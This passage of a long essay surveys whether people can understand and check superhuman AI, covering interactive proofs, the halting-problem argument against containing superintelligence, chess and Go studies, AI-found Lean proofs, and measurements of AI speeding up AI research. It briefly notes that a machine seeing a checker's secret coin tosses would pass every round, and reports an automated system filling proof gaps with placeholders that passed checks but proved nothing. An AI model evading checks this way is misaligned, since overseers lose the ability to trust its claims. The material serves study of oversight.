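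Pierucci and colleagues propose to start from the machine's internal distinctions. They call one a xeno-representation if the machine uses it and people have no adequate concept for it. To find one, researchers would look for a pattern of activity that they can reliably locate in many contexts. Altering the pattern should change the machine's behaviour consistently, but every description researchers try should be poor or unstable. For example, a single pattern might respond to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, a legal exception and a late twist in a computer program. People could roughly describe it as "broken expectations", but the machine might be using a more precise distinction that has no name.

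That example is hypothetical, as are all the xeno-representations Pierucci and colleagues describe. Their mathematical argument doesn't show that real ones exist. A machine with N possible internal states has 2^N possible ways of dividing those states into two groups, so even 300 states would allow far more divisions than anyone could describe one by one. But nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and would be useless to the machine. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any divisions that people can't describe.

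Even a successful experiment would not show that a concept was alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because a xeno-representation is a distinction for which people have no concept yet, and somebody might invent one next year. The modular arithmetic network would have passed the test if people had not yet invented trigonometry. The approach is more useful for managing ignorance, because overseers who had located such a pattern could watch it, suppress it and measure what changed. Pierucci and colleagues say that containment and control may sometimes have to come before understanding. They end by asking whether people will increasingly be able to verify what machines discover before understanding it.

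Mathematicians faced a mild version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer checked more cases than any person could. Heidari and Mohseni note that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. An AI system, however, may produce a proof whose strategy no person understands.

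### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

Checking can go much further than reading a proof. Mahadev's method for quantum computers is an interactive proof, and computer scientists were already studying simpler ones in the 1980s. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised one that uses two networks of points joined by lines. A prover, which may be far more powerful than the checker and may be lying, claims that the networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other.

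For small networks this is easy to see. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other. For large networks it can be very hard, since even 20 points can be relabelled in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. The checker doesn't need to try any of them, and instead does the following:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
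2. The checker shuffles the labels on a copy of that network and sends the copy to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which of the two networks the copy came from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new shuffle.

If the networks are different, the copy matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful prover will be right every time. If they are the same apart from their labels, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an infinitely intelligent prover can only guess and has a one-half chance of passing each round. Its chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is one in 1,048,576, and its chance of passing 40 is less than one in a trillion.

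The checker only has to toss coins and shuffle labels. It can check that the networks differ but learns nothing about why, because it already knew the right answer to every question it asked.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that a checker can use interactive proofs to test any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Such claims include which player can force a win in many chess-like games on large boards, provided the games have a suitable limit on their length. Unlike Mahadev's method, these proofs don't rely on encryption. But an honest prover may need an enormous amount of computation to answer the checker's questions, so a real machine could be right and still be unable to prove it this way.

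The checker also has to keep the coin tosses secret. A machine that could see them, perhaps by breaking into the checker's computer, would pass every round whether or not its claim was true. The mathematics therefore protects people against the machine's intelligence only if ordinary security measures keep the tosses hidden.

A bigger limitation is that the claim has to be stated precisely. The two networks are given in full, and everyone agrees on what "different" means. Park wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form a computer can check, but warns that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. This can happen even in mathematics. One team had an automated system translate an AI-found proof about distances between points into Lean, and the system filled a gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing.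 Another team completed the translation by assuming two deep theorems without proof.

Engineers can state precisely that a new chip design computes the same function as an old one, and a machine far cleverer than they are could prove it to them. But overseers would most like to check claims such as "this system does not intend to deceive us", and nobody knows how to express that as a statement about the numbers inside a machine. Even if the machine were honest about every claim the overseers formulated, the danger could lie in one they hadn't thought of.

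### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the well-known argument that machines can't reliably check a superintelligence for danger, even if somebody defines harm precisely. They base it on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop.

Turing proved that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program will stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H predicts that the program would stop and stopping if H predicts that it would run forever. When someone gives D its own text, H's prediction about D must be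 wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T stops. A checker that could always detect harm could therefore always determine whether a program stops, which is impossible.

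The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's result still allows an algorithm to determine whether some programs will stop. For example, a program that prints one word and ends will clearly stop. A practical checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and its operators could refuse to run anything not declared safe. This would not count as containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because they also require that every harmless program be allowed to run. Their theorem therefore does not rule out a safe method that sometimes blocks harmless programs.

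Alfonseca and colleagues argue that computer scientists can verify only restricted kinds of program, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or poverty would have to be far more general. That may be true, but it is a practical judgement, not part of the proof. The theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence, and they point out that people use their phones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. A superintelligence couldn't have a perfect method for checking its own successors either. So the theorem doesn't show whether a greater mind is harder to check than a lesser one.

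People can sometimes settle particular cases without a general method, as an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown. They discuss busy beavers, very small programs that do as much as possible before stopping. When they wrote, the record among programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, set in 1989, and about 40 other programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the last five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, and the record stood. Six-state programs are far harder, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention one that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops. A program can therefore be tiny and still very difficult to analyse, and there is no guarantee that a given AI system will be one of the manageable ones.

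Engineers can improve their chances of proving that a system is aligned by choosing what to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet some standard of acceptable behaviour. But they point out that engineers could build systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and could require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. Developers don't build today's most capable systems this way, because training produces them as a whole. Even if they did, somebody would first have to write down the standard precisely enough for a proof.

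## How well people have followed superhuman machines so far

Chess and Go players have used superhuman programs for years, and mathematicians began to in 2026. What these groups have learned from the machines is the most direct evidence on whether people can follow a mind that outperforms them.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

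They searched inside the program. When AlphaZero considers a position, one layer of its network holds a list of 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights for those numbers, so that the weighted sum indicates how strongly the concept is present. They found and filtered concepts in four steps:

1. They took two late versions of AlphaZero, one of which would score about 68% against the other, and kept positions in which the two disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in its training.
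2. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that would explain the choice, for example by giving a higher score all along the preferred line.
3. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The pupil was an earlier AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
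4. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games, and then from its activity during games between top human players. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed screening. Each grandmaster then tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

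| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. He or she had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand, and solved two of four afterwards.

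The results are encouraging but slight. All four players improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The improvement may not have come from studying AlphaZero's lines, because no comparison group practised without them and the later puzzles may have been easier. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

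The filtering matters more than the small numbers. Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that another program had learned from examples. Their study therefore shows that people can learn some of a machine's ideas, but it can't be used to estimate what share. The other 98% were not necessarily beyond people, because many of the discarded concepts were probably ideas that chess players already knew, or that applied to only one position.

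### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger record, though not from a designed experiment. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and one of its moves astonished the commentators. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They estimated how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than new moves had been in the past.

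Players can copy a good move without knowing why it is good. In a later study of about 1,200 professionals, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, where memorised sequences help most. But the professionals also made fewer errors, and their worst mistakes became less serious, which is harder to achieve by memory alone because games soon reach positions nobody has prepared for. Younger players gained more than older ones. The programs are still far stronger than the professionals.

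An idea that takes a machine a long search to find can still be easy for a person to understand. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program without using a computer during play. He used a strategy that a second program, trained by researchers to search for weaknesses in the first, had found after more than a million games. The strategy was to build a large loop of stones around one of the opponent's groups while drawing its moves elsewhere on the board.

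### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics is a harder test than a board game, because a proof can be any length and draw on any part of the subject. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude came out on 20 November 2026 as about 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading it for eight hours every day would take about 16.5 years. Alpöge could not simply explain it either. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics.

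Checking the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026), written by the maintainers of the language and its mathematical library, describes the process. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and reported no errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the library's statement, not one that merely looked like it. Several checkers then accepted the proof itself, working from an inert copy so that no malicious code in the original could interfere.

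A single checker could have a bug, but several people have written their own versions in different programming languages. The same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes his own separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of the independent checkers went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. Rubinstein used an AI system to run the tests, but ordinary programs determined whether the proof passed.

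Understanding the proof has taken longer, and some parts have been much easier than others. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Riemann found that the zeros of the zeta function control these irregularities, and he conjectured that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. If one had a larger real part, β, a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x would swing up and down by roughly x^β.

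*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, explains that the proof has one hard estimate. Over long stretches of numbers, the estimate limits sums of this kind to only slightly more than x^(1/2). A zero in the wrong place would break that limit, so there is no such zero. If β were 0.6, for example, the swings at x = 10^20 would be around 10^12, about a hundred times x^(1/2), and the gap would widen as x grew.

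People already follow the step from the limit to the Riemann hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) derives the hypothesis from a limit on a sum of this kind, using the sum's values only at the fourth powers of whole numbers. The six-page note does not prove the limit itself. Holtz wrote it with help from ChatGPT, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

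Most of the difficulty is in that limit. The proof reaches it through a tower of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. When x is 10^20, the tower has around ten billion levels. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas, which is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999 must be 0. Rubinstein's guide to the proof breaks the argument into 15 steps. Its second version, dated 22 November, runs to 265 pages and still relies on 13 hypotheses it does not prove.

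A team in Zagreb has worked through more of the proof. Its leader, Siniša Slijepčević, told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that at least ten outlines had appeared within a day, but they covered only the surface, 15 to 20% of the proof. The team spent four days directing dozens of AI agents to turn the rest into ordinary mathematical writing. In some of the key steps they recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, who were not credited in the code.

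Slijepčević said that mathematicians now understand the key elements well, though a mathematician would probably need several years to check the whole proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it. Both could be right, since someone can know what each stage of a proof achieves without having followed every stage. Heidari and Mohseni count a result as understood only if people can, among other things, challenge the argument without the machine. The new account lets readers challenge it, but so far AI has helped with nearly every explanation.

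### How the proof became shorter

The proof's original length was a poor measure of its difficulty. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take 26 eight-hour days. They also released a version of about 300,000 lines that is easier to follow. Rubinstein and others confirmed that the shorter version proves the same five theorems.

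Simple tidying could not have shortened the code this much. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported that volunteers had used automatic tools to delete everything the final theorems did not need, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and what remained never compiled. Sernau's group instead expanded the definitions until they had one long, flat argument, looked for shortcuts between parts that had been in separate files, and condensed it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all of the new code and its documentation. When the group released the result, no mathematician had read it from beginning to end.

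Alpöge had said that a written version of the original would fill more than 250,000 pages, but admitted on 23 November that this was a joke and apologised, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported. News reports had treated the number as evidence that the proof was too long for people to read. But much of the original was unnecessary detours, so its length mostly reflected how Claude had found the proof rather than how much a reader would have to understand.

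### Badly written proofs

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof was released in Lean and as a 166-page paper, which is not unusually long for a major result. Mathematicians could hardly learn anything from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that the paper "is not written for humans". It doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or show how an idea in one place is useful in another. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

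People who spend months on a proof learn which approaches fail and why. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the proof's "penumbra", and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* quotes his warning that a machine's proof can be entirely correct and still lack it. Another mathematician, Youness Lamzouri, gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours, saying that there was something in it but it was too complicated.

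People can fix poor writing, as another of OpenAI's proofs showed. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, requiring only that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1, rather than equal 1/2. OpenAI released a 49-page proof on 6 October. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University described OpenAI's papers on the subject as horribly written, but within weeks he had condensed the argument to half a page. Mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one relied on hidden connections between old ones.

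The half-page summary is impressive, but it is short because it leaves out what experts already know, so not every reader could use it. Radziwiłł had helped develop some of the techniques the proof relied on, and so was unusually well placed to see what mattered. If a machine's proof used ideas that nobody knew, the first good explanation would have to be much longer.

### When the code and the paper differ

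*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the paper presenting the Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code and found that they do not contain the same argument. Someone who reads that paper to understand the proof therefore can't trust the code to guarantee what it says.

They illustrated the problem with the inequality x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0, which holds when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (When x is 0, that product is −1, but the original expression is 1.) They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The code compiled, so a careless reader might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

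Something similar happened on a larger scale with Navier–Stokes. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code uses a different argument to reach a different limit on the effects of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

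Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is in general even harder than the halting problem. As with the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, people can still get particular cases right. When Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot about the part of the paper with the m + 5 discrepancy, it found the discrepancy in less than four minutes.

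The finding matters to anyone trying to learn from the proof, though it does not cast doubt on the theorem. Lean can confirm that a result is true while the explanation people read is wrong or describes a different argument. AI-written accounts of the Riemann proof carry the same risk. Root.cz mentions two, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and notes that nobody independent had yet reviewed them in full. Lean could check Sernau's shorter code automatically, but somebody has to think through an explanation to check it.

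### A barrier or a delay

In nearly every case so far, people have understood more over time, as explanatory optimism predicts. Go professionals improved within a few years, and Radziwiłł needed weeks. Two weeks after the Riemann proof appeared, mathematicians had an outline, a much shorter version and several long accounts of the details. By 29 November the AI company Axiom Math had announced an extension of the method to a wider family of functions, although the extension assumes three outside results without proving them in Lean. There is no known case in which specialists worked for years on a machine's result, with good explanations and tools, and made no progress.

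Incomplete understanding is also normal in human mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that some papers have twenty authors who each understand their own part, and that nobody understands the whole. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo of Stanford wrote without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months examining it, and many specialists still preferred to wait before giving an opinion. So the fact that nobody fully understands Claude's proof after two weeks is hardly a sign of a barrier to human understanding.

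But a barrier would look much the same at this stage. People would quickly understand whatever resembled existing mathematics, as they did with the surface of the Riemann proof, and then slow down. The 2026 proofs are at most months old, so it is too early to tell whether people face a barrier or a delay.

The tests so far of whether people can follow these machines have also been unusually easy. Language models learn from human writing, so it is not surprising that their proofs use human ideas, such as the results of Tadić and Muić. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games, but people invented chess and its rules fit on a page. A more telling test would be to follow a system that had developed its own concepts over a long period in a subject as open as mathematics, which nobody has yet had to do.

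It is also unclear how much of the progress is due to people. Tao has divided mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, letting the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot manage the others by themselves. AI has also sped up the explaining of the Riemann proof. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that people might come to need AI both to generate theories and to explain them, a dependency with "no obvious exit". That would not matter much if people who had learned an idea from the machine could then explain it to others without the machine's help, as a chess player can after a lesson. Nobody has yet shown that people can do this for the hardest parts of the Riemann proof.

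A growing delay in understanding machines' results can have the same effect as being unable to understand them. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on a single day in October. Suppose machines produce 400 important results a year and specialists can work through 100. After ten years 3,000 would be waiting, and specialists who took them in order would reach the newest one 30 years later. Even if people were able to understand every result, they would fall further behind each year. Mathematicians can wait, or choose the results that interest them most. Overseers of AI systems may not be able to do either, particularly as AI takes on more of AI research, because they would need to understand a dangerous change before the system acted on it.

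## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The growth models assume a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research produces better AI. Researchers have got quite different results when measuring how much of the work AI does, how much faster people work with its help, and how quickly AI models improve.

### Who writes the code

By autumn 2026, AI wrote more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind. But *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the company's new model, gives as its first finding on AI research that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration.

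The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that between April and September, the share of code changes that DeepMind's staff handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. The other 88% or so still needed human steering or contributions. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong. DeepMind based much of its assessment on a survey of 12 senior staff.

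The 88% figure rules out full automation but leaves room for a large speed-up. If all changes took equal effort and AI gave no help with the 88% that needed people, the whole job would go only about 14% faster, even if the delegated changes took no time. But AI presumably helps with many of the changes that need people too, and the figure doesn't measure how much.

DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, about 30% faster. The difference is not statistically significant, so the data don't show whether the pace changed. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

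In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, adds that Google intends to keep people overseeing the process. His statement conflicts with the October report less than it seems to, because AI could do a lot of the work behind each improvement without raising the pace. Ideas get harder to find, and the extra help might only make up for that. Google had also released newer models since Argon.

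The interview and the report still partly disagree. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for both the faster pace and the better models, whereas the report had credited computing power and investment for Argon's high score. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview included no figure for self-improvement's contribution. Unless DeepMind publishes its index for the newer models, the October numbers are the better evidence.

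### How much faster developers work

The amount of code a company produces is a poor guide to how fast its research goes. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had increased the lines of code its staff merged by a factor of eight, and staff estimated that they were about four times as productive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discussed these figures in July and thought that neither could be translated into research speed.

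A 2025 controlled trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

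The slowdown is out of date. The developers mostly used models from early 2025, which could not do long tasks unsupervised. METR began a second trial later that year, in which the returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. This probably underestimates the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they would have hated to do by hand, so the trial missed much of the work on which AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The lesson about people's judgement of their own speed holds up better than the slowdown, but that judgement is getting harder to check because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

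### A doubling at Anthropic

A company could also compare its own progress before and after it adopted AI tools. A METR team did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the loop so far, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative.

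METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the team would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article by thezvi that quotes the findings at length, reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

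The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

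Staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that users of Anthropic's best internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as a faster company. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. The remaining 45% might include waiting for experiments to run, which is the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

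METR warned that its index may exaggerate real progress because it uses tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

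Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the missing details could help competitors go faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to take METR's 80% largely on trust.

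They have some reason to hesitate. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not good enough then to explain the change. The speed of Anthropic's progress also doubled once, about a year later, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same method. This would also explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It doesn't explain METR's finding that AI's contribution has been growing since, but most of the evidence for that is in the material Anthropic removed.

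In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How well models predict text

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage went, using text the model has not seen. At each point, someone looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of

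−ln(probability)

over all the tokens. A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of its models' loss on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and the model that began producing important new mathematics had a loss of about 0.76 (47%). Nobody knew beforehand what a model would be able to do at any of these levels.

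In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

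The loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so this does not mean that AI as a whole was improving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. According to further figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, and three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. AI therefore progressed rapidly by other means in the years when the loss hardly moved.

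The loss can also understate progress. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI does not know where it is. Near the floor, a small fall in loss might represent a large gain in ability.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a fuller version of the same explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, ordinary human progress had accumulated and then appeared all at once. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 took about four years, an average of around 0.06 a year, so a delay followed by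 a release could produce a very steep line even if nobody worked faster.

Better data is another possible explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiment was far smaller than anything at OpenAI and ended before the loss began to fall quickly, so it shows only that this explanation is plausible. AI might also have helped to improve the data.

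Part of the bend might be an artefact. thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI used a fairly small sample. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each newer token tends to contain more text and be harder to predict, so if the figures do not correct for this, they would hide some of the progress in 2024. That could exaggerate the contrast, but the change came well before February 2026, so it could not have caused the sudden fall.

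Kaplan (2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. A second company's curve is useful because OpenAI's two-year delay was specific to OpenAI, so a bend in several companies' curves at the same time would be harder to explain by one company's backlog.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. It is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

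| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos at about 16 hours. The method was nearing its limit by then, because the model could solve nearly every task in METR's collection at least half the time. Even for Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

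Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are all software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that a computer scores every task, that none involves working with anyone else, and that mistakes seldom have consequences. These objections apply more to the length of the time horizon than to its growth, since the horizon at 80% success is shorter but has grown at a similar rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also challenges the growth, using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied.

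### What the data imply for the growth equation

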